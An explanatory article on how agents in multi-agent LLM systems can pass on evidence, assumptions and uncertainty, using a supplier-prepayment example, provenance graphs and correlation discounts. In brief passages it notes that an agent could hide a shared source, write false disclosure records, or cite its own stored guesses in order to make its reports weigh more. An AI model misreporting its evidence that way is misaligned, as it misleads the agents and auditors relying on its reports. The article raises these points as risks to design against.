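# Epistemic transparency in multi-agent systems: how agents disclose evidence, assumptions and uncertainty

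## What agents leave out when they pass on a result

Epistemic transparency means making an agent's evidence, assumptions and uncertainty visible to other agents and to auditors. An agent is a program that takes in information, makes decisions, and then acts or reports. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines agents more briefly as LLMs "autonomously using tools in a loop". Several agents working on one task form a multi-agent system.

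The term "epistemic transparency" is new, and its meaning is not settled. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) use it to describe whether a single model tells its user when a document contradicts the model's internal knowledge, keeps the document's claims separate from its own, and lets the user check them. In a multi-agent system, the reader is another program, which may spend money based on what it reads.

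Anthropic's research system divides work in the usual way. A lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents, each with its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings, which the lead agent assembles into an answer. Such teams can be large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using a shared database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Formal mathematics is unusual because software checks every step of a proof, so one agent can build on another's lemma without knowing how confident the other agent was. No comparable software exists for checking a claim that a supplier will deliver.

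### What travels in a handoff

A handoff occurs when one agent passes a result to another, which then relies on it. The result may be a tool call (a structured request to run software), a filled-in form, or a few paragraphs of summary. In the subagent design that Anthropic documents for developers, the parent agent receives only the subagent's final message, not the intermediate tool calls or their results. For example, a subagent can read dozens of files and return one concise summary.

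Agents leave things out deliberately, and this is mostly sensible, since a subagent would be of little use if the parent agent had to read everything it read. Any criticism should therefore be about which things they leave out. Ordinary message formats bias agents towards omitting the grounds for a decision, because they have a place for the decision and usually none for the grounds.

Some systems pass on much more. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes how one agent transfers a conversation to another. By default, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation history. The developer can filter that history before the transfer and add a small payload, such as a reason or a priority. Passing on everything is better than passing on a single word, but a transcript holds only what the first agent wrote and what its tools returned, which may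 not show how close the agent came to choosing otherwise. A single worrying line on page 40 is also of little use to the next agent, even though it is available. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, makes the general point that available information is not necessarily meaningful or usable to whoever observes it.

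Agents can leave out information without bad intent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists information asymmetries, where one party knows something another does not, among the main risk factors in multi-agent systems. It notes that these can cause coordination failures even between agents with the same goal. Failures between agents also occur in practice. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica and colleagues, 2025) groups 14 failure modes into three categories, one of which is misalignment between agents. The systems it covers ran on models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

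According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently to the extent that they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. But the clean outputs that make this cooperation work also leave out the agents' doubts about their results.

### Confidence laundering

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's uncertainty is lost when it passes on a result. Before it acts, an agent may have spread its belief over several options, but the interface accepts only one. An agent split 51 to 49 between two tools emits the same tool call as an agent that was 99% sure of the first, so the next agent can't tell from the call how sure the previous one was. Mathematically, the step from belief to message is a many-to-one projection.

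What exactly disappears depends on the kind of message. Shi and colleagues go through the common ones:

- A tool call can hide doubt about whether this was a suitable tool.
- A search query can hide doubt about what information the task called for.
- A retrieved passage can hide how much relevant evidence the search missed.
- A field in a form can hide doubt about whether the agent extracted the right value.

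The message also looks finished, because a complete tool call will run and a correctly filled form will pass validation whether or not the contents are trustworthy. Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for the loss of uncertainty at a handoff, which makes a shaky result look firm to the receiving agent. The format alone can cause this, even if no agent intends to mislead. In their experiments, receiving models were less overconfident when a signal of uncertainty came with the message.

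The second agent can re-examine the result it receives, and often should. It might notice that a passage is thin or that two figures conflict. But it can't recover the alternatives that the first agent weighed and discarded, because it never received them.

Shi and colleagues describe uncertainty as "structurally erased" by such formats, and that seems right for a format with no room for doubt. It is a fact about the format, however, and people design formats. Add a slot for confidence and the near-tie and the firm choice no longer produce the same message. (Shi and colleagues reply that one number still hides *why* the agent was unsure, which is fair.)

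A field for uncertainty is useful only if the agent reports its uncertainty there. Luo and colleagues took questions that five frontier models reliably answered correctly on their own, added a document arguing for a wrong answer, and asked each model for an answer with a short justification. Only about a third of the responses pointed out that the document conflicted with the answer the model gave without it. For Gemini and two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the conflict appeared substantially more often in the reasoning trace, the working text a model produces before its answer, than in the justification the user would read. For Claude, it appeared more often in the justification. These were single models answering a user, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to handoffs between agents. But the results suggest that some of the loss happens while the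 agent is writing its message, before the message format has any effect.

### Disclosure to agents and disclosure to auditors

Here, an agent's "disclosure record" means whatever evidence, assumptions and uncertainty it attaches to a result. The record has two kinds of reader, who need different things from it.

An agent that receives a result has to act on it, often within seconds, so it needs something it can use at once, such as a probability to compare with a threshold or a flag that triggers a second check. An auditor (a person, or a program working for one) checks later whether the record was true, and needs to know which document the reporting agent read, in which version, and when. The receiving agent can use "17% chance of failure", but the auditor can't check that figure on its own. A complete log of every file the reporting agent opened gives the auditor something to check, but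 the receiving agent can't readily act on it.

Xia, Zhu and colleagues' survey, *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), draws much the same distinction between signals that technical components use to control the system and signals that reach users, organisations or auditors. Its example is an assistant that answers staff questions about procurement policy. If the search finds too few relevant clauses, the system searches again. A verifier's score then determines whether the draft answer goes to a human reviewer. If the answer goes straight to the member of staff, the system also records its confidence in the audit log. Xia and colleagues argue that these uses of uncertainty set different standards. Control during the run needs stable thresholds, while assurance afterwards depends more on scope, traceability and coverage than on numerical precision. They also warn that governance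 cannot restore a signal that the system lost between two of its components.

People who build these systems are similarly divided over what "transparency" means. In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of early adopters, it sometimes meant audit logs that would let developers and users follow the agents' communication step by step, and sometimes meant seeing what an agent knows when it makes a decision.

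Both of these differ from studying a model's internals. One of the main forms of interpretability research examines the numerical activity inside a model to work out how it produces its outputs. This might one day reveal uncertainty that an agent never reported, and Shi and colleagues propose sending part of a model's internal state along with the message. But a purchasing agent checking whether a supplier filed its accounts on time needs the filing date, not an explanation of how the research agent's model works.

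Publishing an agent's code, even with the model's parameters, shows how the agent would handle any supplier but not what it found out about this one. A company can keep its model secret and still have its agents attach a full disclosure record to each result. The drawback of relying on records alone is that the agent writes them itself, so they can be incomplete or false.

### The supplier example

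A small numerical example shows the harm an omission can do. A company uses three agents to decide whether to pay a supplier in advance. A research agent gathers facts about the supplier, an analyst agent uses them to estimate the probability that the supplier will fail to deliver, and a purchasing agent makes the decision.

Prepaying gains the company 20,000 euros if the supplier performs (a discount, say) and loses it 100,000 euros if the supplier fails. Not prepaying yields 0. If *p* is the probability of failure, the expected value of prepaying, in euros, is

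20,000 × (1 − *p*) − 100,000 × *p* = 20,000 − 120,000 × *p*

which is positive only while *p* is below 1/6, or 16.7%.

The analyst agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives a claim before considering the evidence at hand. Its prior that this supplier will fail is 5%. The agent is assuming, or taking as given without having checked, that this supplier is like suppliers in general, 5% of whom fail. At that probability, prepaying has an expected value of 14,000 euros, so the purchasing agent should prepay.

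Now suppose the research agent discovers that the supplier filed its annual accounts late. This is evidence, meaning an observation whose probability depends on whether the claim is true. Late accounts occur among 80% of suppliers that fail and 20% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 80% / 20% = 4.

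Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance of failure means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 19, and converting back to a probability gives 4/(4 + 19) = 17.4%. Counting 1,000 typical suppliers leads to the same place:

| | Late accounts | Accounts on time | Total |
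|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier fails | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supplier performs | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 suppliers with late accounts, 40 fail, which is 17.4% and just over the 16.7% limit. Prepaying now has an expected loss of about 870 euros, so the purchasing agent should not prepay.

Suppose, however, that the research agent shortens its findings to "established supplier, no defaults on record" and leaves out the accounts. The analyst agent has nothing to update on, so it reports 5%. The purchasing agent then expects to gain 14,000 euros and prepays, when the true expectation is a loss of about 870 euros. The analyst and purchasing agents have both reasoned correctly from what they received. These figures are the same whether the research agent left out the accounts to save space or because it wanted the deal to go through.

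Leaving out weaker evidence would have mattered less. With this prior and these payoffs, a single piece of evidence changes the decision only if its likelihood ratio is above 3.8, and the ratio for late accounts is just above that. A sign with a ratio of 3 would have raised the chance of failure to 13.6%, and prepaying would still have been the better choice.

The handoff from the analyst agent to the purchasing agent can go wrong even if the research agent reports everything. If the analyst agent sends only a recommendation, the purchasing agent receives the same advice to prepay at a 1% chance of failure as at 16%. The expected gain is 18,800 euros at 1% but only 800 euros at 16%, where one more piece of mildly bad news would reverse the advice.

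Good calibration is not enough to protect the buyer. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in five of the suppliers it gives a 20% chance of failure should fail. An analyst agent that never learns about late accounts, and so reports 5% for every supplier, is perfectly calibrated over the thousand in the table, because 50 of them fail. But its estimate is wrong for each of the 230 that filed late, and if the company prepays all of those, it can expect to lose 200,000 euros on them.

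## Recording evidence and counting a shared source once

The analyst agent in the supplier example can also go wrong by counting the late accounts more than once. Suppose the company sends out three research agents. One reads the public company register, one reads a credit bureau's summary and one reads an article in the trade press, and all three report that the supplier filed late. If the analyst agent treats these as three independent pieces of evidence, it multiplies the odds by 4 three times:

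1/19 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/19

That is a 77% chance of failure. But the bureau and the journalist both took the filing date from the register, so the odds should rise by a factor of 4 only once, for the one late filing. This gives 17.4%, as before.

The purchasing agent would refuse to prepay at either figure, so the mistake does little damage. Counting good news more than once is more dangerous. Suppose the analyst agent has two independent warning signs, the late accounts and a customer's lawsuit with a likelihood ratio of 3, and one reassuring sign, a press release about new orders with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The odds of failure are then 6 to 19, or a 24% chance, and prepaying loses 8,800 euros on average. If three websites reprint the press release and the analyst agent counts the reprints as three separate signs, the odds fall to 1.5 to 19, or 7.3%, and the purchasing agent prepays, expecting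 to gain about 11,200 euros.

Copies like these are common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of the labelled pairs were wire stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and missed many matching articles.

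Agent systems also duplicate evidence themselves. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes how a lead agent can send one document to several subagents, or feed one agent's output into another, and then mistake the resulting agreement for independent confirmation.

### A graph from source to report

To avoid this, the analyst agent needs to know where each claim came from. Engineers call such a record provenance, and they usually store it as a graph. Each node is a document, a summary or a report, and an arrow runs from one node to another if someone used the first to make the second. For the three research agents the graph contains these paths:

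- register entry → first report
- register entry → credit bureau's summary → second report
- register entry → trade-press article → third report

An evidence root is the original source that one or more reports derive from. In the graph, it is a node with no arrows leading into it. The three reports have different authors, wordings and web addresses, but they share one root.

*Prov-dm*, the data model behind the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standards, provides a standard vocabulary for such graphs. It has entities (such as documents), activities (such as a search) and agents (anyone or anything responsible for an entity). The documentation for prov, a software library that implements the model, lists several kinds of derivation, including revision, quotation and a link to a primary source. Most of what an LLM agent does fits this scheme. The standard can record that a report used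 the register, for example, but it has no link to show whether the register supports or contradicts the report, because that depends on comparing their content. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, adds links for "supports" and "contradicts".

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, turn the graph into a test of independence. Two reports are independent only if each has at least one recognised root and they have no root in common. With *A* and *B* for the two sets of roots, the condition is

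*A* ≠ ∅, *B* ≠ ∅ and *A* ∩ *B* = ∅

Both sets must be non-empty because a report with no recorded source shares no root with any other report. Without this requirement, such a report would count as independent of all others, and an agent could give its reports more weight by failing to record their sources.

He and Yu also restrict how a claim's status can change. An agent may store a model's guess in memory as a hypothesis, but no later step may relabel it as an observed event. Otherwise the agent could later retrieve the guess, restate it, and end up citing itself. In 24 hand-written cases, their mechanism blocked all 19 unsafe claims and let through the five legitimate ones, while a simpler rule based only on source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe claims. These cases test whether the program follows its own rules. They didn't involve a language model, so they provide little evidence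 of how well an agent would fill in the graph.

The test is strict, and recording only a pass or fail loses information. If one report rests on the register and another on the register plus a bank reference, they fail the test, although the bank reference is new. So the disclosure record should list the roots themselves and identify each by something that stays the same when agents pass the claim on. It could use the register's own number for the filing, but not a web address, since the three research agents each had a different one.

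### Why the texts of the reports can't settle it

The analyst agent can't rely on reading the reports to work out which ones repeat each other, because Bara shows that no method can do this reliably in general.

The argument needs a definition of a report that adds nothing. Let Θ be the matter in question (here, whether the supplier fails), *R* the reports an agent already holds, and *Z* a new one. The new report adds nothing if

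*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *Z* reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average, for an agent that already has *R*. When it is zero, the agent should keep the same probability whatever *Z* contains. Bara calls such a report an "epistemic Sybil extension", after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many participants.

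This definition doesn't depend on wording, so a long report that looks original may add nothing, and a report identical to the last one may add a lot if its author investigated separately. Whether a report adds anything also depends on *R*. The credit bureau's summary adds nothing about the filing date for an agent that has read the register, but it is informative for an agent that hasn't.

For the proof, take a yes-or-no question with even odds, and reports that are each right with probability *p*. Two reports arrive, and both answer yes. There are two ways this could have come about:

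- The second report is a copy of the first. The probability of yes is then just *p*.
- The two authors investigated separately. The probability of yes is then *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which is higher.

With *p* = 0.7, the correct probability is 70% if the second report is a copy and 84.5% if it isn't. The texts are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the texts must give the same probability in both, and it will be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them. Choosing the probability at random doesn't help, because the same bound applies to the average error. The bound holds even when the rule includes how reliable each report is, which an analyst agent usually won't know.

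Bara acknowledges that statisticians have studied dependent sources for decades. The argument rules out a guarantee, but similarity can still be a useful clue because copies often look alike. Its usefulness depends on who does the copying. Metales and colleagues found that their text-matching program caught 92% of reprints that had lost their credit line, first line and final third. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the program caught none of the 600 rewrites. A second method, which looks for names missing from the earlier article, separated such rewrites from independent reports but recognised only 17% of naturally occurring articles that shared a source. Agents reword nearly everything they pass on, so a system that relies on matching text will miss most of the copies its own agents make.

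### How much a second reading adds

Agents can read the same source differently, so counting all reports from one source as a single report overcorrects. For example, one agent may misread a footnote in a supplier's accounts that a second agent reads correctly.

Bara uses a simple model to work out what further readings are worth. Let Θ now be a quantity, such as the supplier's true revenue. The source states Θ plus an error with variance σ². Each of *m* agents reads the source and adds an error of its own, with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of the *m* reports has an error variance of σ² + ν²/*m*. Precision is 1 divided by the variance:

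*J*ₘ = 1 / (σ² + ν²/*m*)

More readings shrink only the second term. Precision therefore rises towards 1/σ², the precision of a single perfect reading, but never exceeds it. This is a special case of the data-processing inequality in information theory, under which reports made only from a source can't together contain more information about Θ than the source does.

It is often handier to express the same thing as a discount. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two reports, which in this model is σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of a report's error variance that comes from the source. Each of the *m* reports then deserves a weight of

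1 / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)]

compared with an independent report, so together they are worth *m* / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)] independent reports. At ρ = 0 every report counts in full, and at ρ = 1 all of them together count as one. Survey statisticians have used this correction since the 1960s.

In the supplier example, the analyst agent can apply the discount by raising the likelihood ratio of 4 to the power of the number of reports that remain after it:

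| Correlation ρ | Three reports count as | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 64 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 17.4% |

Three retellings of one filing date belong in the bottom row. The middle row is only a rough guide. Its discount is exact for normally distributed errors of equal size and equal correlation, but whether a filing was late is a yes-or-no question.

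When the agents all run on the same model, they may also misread the source in the same way. If γ is the correlation between their reading errors, the ceiling on precision drops from 1/σ² to 1/(σ² + γν²), because adding more agents can't average out a mistake that they all make.

### One memo, thirty-two reports

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so it couldn't know the figures from its training. Each memo gave one segment's revenue outright, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth on the previous quarter, and the model had to work out the total. The revenue implied by each memo differed from the true revenue by a small random amount, to simulate an imperfect source.

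Bara then combined the reports twice, once treating every report as independent (the naive method) and once using the shared-root formula above. Each method produced ranges meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Bara measured how often they did, which statisticians call coverage.

With one memo per company and one report on it, the naive method's coverage was 0.940. With 32 reports on the same memo, coverage fell to 0.263, so the method was right about a quarter of the time although its stated confidence was 95%. The shared-root method's coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940.

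Was the sheer number of reports to blame? To find out, Bara fixed the number at 16 and varied how many separate memos they came from:

| Memos behind the 16 reports | Naive coverage | Shared-root coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.860 |
| 16 | 0.927 | 0.927 |

The gap between the two methods narrowed steadily as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos they were statistically indistinguishable. A large number of reports is not a problem if they come from many different original sources.

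The shared-root method still fell short of 95% coverage when there was only one memo, because the model repeated its mistakes across readings. Averaging 32 readings of a memo cut the error variance by only 18%, compared with the 65% expected if the reading errors had been independent. Bara estimated γ at 0.719 from a separate set of companies. With these figures, ρ is about 0.81, and 32 readings are worth about 1.2 independent reports. A version of the formula that included γ restored coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test that version only after seeing the simpler one fail, so this evidence is more tentative.

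The last experiment tested a common shortcut, merging reports that look alike. Each company had four reports, drawn either from one memo or from four. Bara kept the numbers in each report but replaced the explanation with text in either similar or different wording, and a program then grouped the reports by similarity. Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four shifted it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The program could wrongly merge reports from different memos or wrongly split reports from the same memo, and at every threshold at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

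These results all come from one small model and one kind of artificial document, with wordings Bara chose to stress the shortcut. They show how the failure happens but don't measure how often it happens in real systems. A more accurate model wouldn't fix the naive method, because 32 perfect readings of one memo would still be 32 copies of the same evidence.

### Whether models use what the record shows

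Recording where evidence originated does not help if the receiving agent ignores the record, as some models do. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, looked at clinical trials, where a single trial often leads to several papers. They showed GPT-5.5 two papers and asked which came from a trial not yet represented in the evidence. It chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three medical claims. But when asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence for the same claims, it marked a later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration all 15 times. It did not make this mistake with exact repeats.

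Krishna and colleagues then labelled each paper with its trial and added an instruction to combine the evidence by trial. On two further claims, this reduced GPT-5.5's error from four calls in five to none, and the model still gave credit to papers that came from another trial. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time with or without the instruction.

Metales and colleagues saw a similar split in models that are now mostly old or small. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of false claims about invented people after reading three identical reports, but none when a note explained that the reports were reprints of one wire story. The same note had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. For models like these, removing the copies before the model sees them is safer. When Metales and colleagues gave phi4 only one report from each chain of copies, the share of copied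 lies it accepted fell from at least 57% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

But a flat rule to count each source once can also do harm. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using 2,976 small puzzles, each with a yes-or-no question, two sources and three reports from each source. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and reports from the same source ranged from independent to identical, in four steps. The prompt stated these figures, so they could measure the harm against each puzzle's exact posterior, meaning the correct probability given everything in the prompt.

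The puzzles also give the exact value of a second and third report that agree with the first. At a correlation of 0.3, the second is worth 0.53 of an independent report and the third 0.18, so the three together are worth 1.70, compared with 1.88 under the discount formula. At a correlation of 0.6, the exact total is 1.27 and the formula gives 1.36. For yes-or-no evidence of this kind, the formula is a decent approximation that slightly overstates the total.

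Without any special instruction, two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, came within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but one or two of the 2,976 puzzles. Shao and colleagues then told them to use only the earliest report from each source. Both models followed this instruction perfectly, and their answers got worse wherever the later reports contained information. In the puzzles where the reports were independent, the instruction introduced a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

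Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, so the instruction improved its answers at correlations of 0.6 and 1 but made them worse at 0 and 0.3. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the four models, tended to repeat the prior it was given. It followed the instruction poorly but still improved a little on the puzzles with independent reports.

A milder instruction did almost no damage to any of the four models. They were told that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid overcounting or undercounting. On this evidence, a disclosure record should distinguish a copy from a fresh reading of the same source, and "count each source once" is a sensible default only for copies.

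The two strong models scored nearly perfectly because the prompt told them the correlation. Shao and colleagues also ran 998 of the puzzles with only a verbal description of how dependent the reports were, and the two models matched the exact answer in 319 and 435 of them. They could hardly have done much better without the correlation figures. An analyst agent working on real suppliers will have a verbal description at best.

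### True sources and shared errors

A complete graph can still lead back to a false source. In the supplier example, every arrow would be correct even if the supplier had filed on time and a clerk at the register had typed the wrong date. He and Yu distinguish several properties that are easily confused. A digital signature, for example, proves who wrote a message but not whether the writer was honest or well informed. A claim can also be false despite meeting every rule about evidence, or true without any support.

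The graph may also be false or incomplete. Bara notes that if independent evidence carries more weight, an agent gains by hiding a source it shares with others. Tamper-proof logs make it harder to alter a record later, but they don't stop an agent from writing a false one. Some links also go unrecorded without any dishonesty. A bank reference and a customer's reference look like two roots, but both may rest on what the supplier's sales director told them. *SCAFFOLD* (Cho and Gupta, 2026) makes the general point that a missing link between two nodes doesn't prove that they are statistically independent.

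The agents' own models are another link of this kind. Two agents may read entirely different documents and still make the same mistake, because they learned the same bad habit in training. Several groups have measured how strongly models' errors correlate:

- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by small models. The errors of two answers from one model correlated at 0.906, so by the discount formula 30 answers were worth 1.10. For different models the figure was 0.591.
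- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which made nine votes worth about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families, whose errors correlated at 0.77 on average. For human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3.

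So using different models helps, but less than one might hope. The figures also vary too much to give a standard value for ρ. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that the correlation changes with the models, the task and the way the agents communicate, and that it is often higher when agents debate or work in a chain than when they work separately. Cho and Gupta warn that the discount formula can't be applied directly when the correlation is unknown.

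The company could estimate ρ for its own agents by running them on past suppliers whose outcomes it knows. Until then, the cautious choice for agents that share both a root and a model is to set ρ to 1, although this discards anything a second reading might have caught. The graph can at least include the model and version behind each report, so the analyst agent can see that reports may contain the same errors, though not how strongly those errors correlate.

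## Stating assumptions and starting beliefs

Two analyst agents can read the same register entry showing a supplier's late accounts, reason correctly from it and still send the purchasing agent very different probabilities that the supplier will fail. One agent might start from a prior of 5%, the failure rate among suppliers in general, and the other from 20%, because it compares this supplier with young firms in the same trade. If both multiply their odds of failure by 4 because of the late accounts, the first agent's probability rises to 17.4%. The second agent's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a 50% chance of failure.

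A purchasing agent that receives only "17.4%" and "50%" can't tell why they differ. The second agent might also have started from 5% and found much worse news, since a likelihood ratio of 19 would take it to 50%. If that news includes the late accounts, the purchasing agent should adopt 50%, because the second agent knows everything the first does and more. But if only the priors differ, the purchasing agent has to decide which group of past suppliers this one resembles. Averaging the two reports to 33.7% is wrong in the first case and arbitrary in the second.

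Sending the prior and the likelihood ratio separately removes the ambiguity. The purchasing agent can then identify one piece of evidence and two priors, and apply the ratio of 4 to whichever prior it chooses. Any two of the prior, the ratio and the final probability determine the third, so an agent that already reports its final probability only has to add one number.

The separate figures also show how much the decision not to prepay depends on the prior, which someone may have rounded. With a ratio of 4, prepaying is better whenever the prior is below 1/21 (about 4.8%). At a prior of 4%, the late accounts raise the chance of failure only to 14.3%, and prepaying gains about 2,860 euros on average.

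An agent should also state what evidence its prior already includes. For example, an agent assessing a supplier might start from the 17.4% failure rate among suppliers that file their accounts late. If it then multiplies the odds of failure by 4 because this supplier filed late, it counts the same fact twice and reports 45.7%.

### When exchanging probabilities is enough

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors (their probabilities after seeing their evidence) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem seems to support the idea that agents could exchange probabilities until they agree, without stating their assumptions and starting beliefs.

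The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that the two people commonly know to contain the true one. The first person's posterior is the same number, *q*₁, for everything they might have observed within that set, so the probability of the event given the whole set is also *q*₁. By the same argument, it is *q*₂, the second person's posterior. Because the two share a prior, these are the same probability, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

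The theorem doesn't apply to priors of 5% and 20%, and the two analyst agents can keep reporting 17.4% and 50% indefinitely without either making a mistake. Aumann mentions the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational people's probabilities differ only because they have different information. On that view, the gap between the priors is a sign that the agents have information they haven't shared, such as which past suppliers each had in mind.

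Knowing each other's probabilities is also not enough to make two agents agree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, which can be pictured as cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card, and each agent judges the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. The first agent learns only whether the card is in the lower or the upper pair, and the second learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, the first agent's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, even though each can work out the other's.

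Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that taking turns to announce probabilities closes such gaps. If the agents share a prior and have finitely many possible observations, they agree after finitely many turns. With the cards it goes like this:

1. The first agent announces 1/2. It would do so for any card, so the second agent learns nothing.
2. The second agent announces 1/3, which tells the first that the card isn't the 4.
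3. The first agent announces 1/2 again. Had the card been the 3, it would now have announced 0, so the second agent can rule out the 3.
4. The second agent moves to 1/2, and they agree.

At each step, the listener infers what the speaker must have seen from the number the speaker gives. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out that this is very different from haggling towards a middle figure. The inference requires the listener to know everything the speaker might have observed. An analyst agent rarely knows that about a research agent that has been searching the web.

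It is also hard to tell from a probability estimate how much evidence is behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people estimate the chance that a coin of unknown bias will next land heads, starting with every bias equally likely. Someone who has seen one head gives 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If the other person has seen a single tail and gives 1/3, pooling their tosses leads to 1/2 when the first person has seen one head and 4/7 when they have seen three heads and a tail, although the two people announce the same pair of estimates in both cases.

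An auditor is in a worse position, because they can learn almost nothing about whether the agents reasoned well from a log of exchanged probabilities. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite sequence of alternating probabilities could come from two perfectly rational agents with a common prior. They construct a case in which the agents agree on 1/4 for several turns and then jump to 3/4. They rule out only sequences in which one agent announces 0% or 100% and the other does not immediately agree.

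### The two-coin case

Agents can also agree immediately without learning anything from each other. For example, two agents each see a different fair coin after it is tossed, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Whichever side an agent sees, the other coin has a 50% chance of matching it. Both agents therefore always report 50%, so their reports carry no information and repeating the exchange doesn't help. If each agent reported "heads" or "tails" instead, both would immediately know whether the coins match.

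Reporting likelihood ratios doesn't help here. Heads is equally probable whether or not the coins match, so each agent's ratio is 1, and combining the ratios leaves the odds unchanged. Reporting the ratio separately solves the problem of differing priors, but in this case the agents need to share the evidence itself.

Something similar can happen when a company pays a supplier. One agent has read the bank account number on the invoice, and another has the one from the original contract. Neither number is evidence of fraud by itself, but a mismatch between them is a serious warning. If each agent reported only "no sign of fraud", both reports would be honest and well reasoned, but they would be useless because they wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

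*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) shows that if agents' observations are independent once the outcome is known, agreement does pool their information, and near-agreement nearly does. The paper uses a version of the coin example, which fails this condition because anyone who knows that the coins match can infer one from the other. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) reaches a similar result for information with diminishing returns, where each observation is worth less to someone who already has the others. Reports that share a source need the corrections described earlier before anyone multiplies their ratios.

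Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved in 1982 that failures like the two coins are rare in a mathematical sense, because a slight change to the probabilities usually removes them. The LessWrong review illustrates this with two agents who each see one of two dice and estimate the chance that the dice match. If the dice are fair, both agents report 1/6 whatever they see, so neither learns what the other saw. If the six faces instead have different probabilities, all between 16.4% and 17.0%, an agent's estimate reveals which face it saw.

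This fix can easily fail in practice. If the message format rounds to whole percentages, at least four of the six faces produce the same report of 17%. Agents that round, or that can't do the backward inference, will get stuck far more often than the theorem suggests. It is simpler for them to send what they saw.

### Listing the assumptions that matter

An agent makes too many assumptions to list, and a complete list would make the important ones hard to find. The disclosure record should include the ones that would change the decision if they were false. Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026) call these "load-bearing" premises in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*.

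Each entry should have a basis, an owner and an observation that would refute it. For the decision not to prepay at a 17.4% chance of failure, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Basis | Owner | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of comparable suppliers fail | Records of past suppliers | Credit manager | A better count showing 4.7% or less |
| 20% of suppliers that perform file late | The same records | Credit manager | A better count showing 22% or more |
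| The register has the right filing date | Register entry | Head of research | A stamped receipt showing the accounts were on time |
| A failure would cost 100,000 euros | Draft contract | Finance director | A bank guarantee for half the sum |

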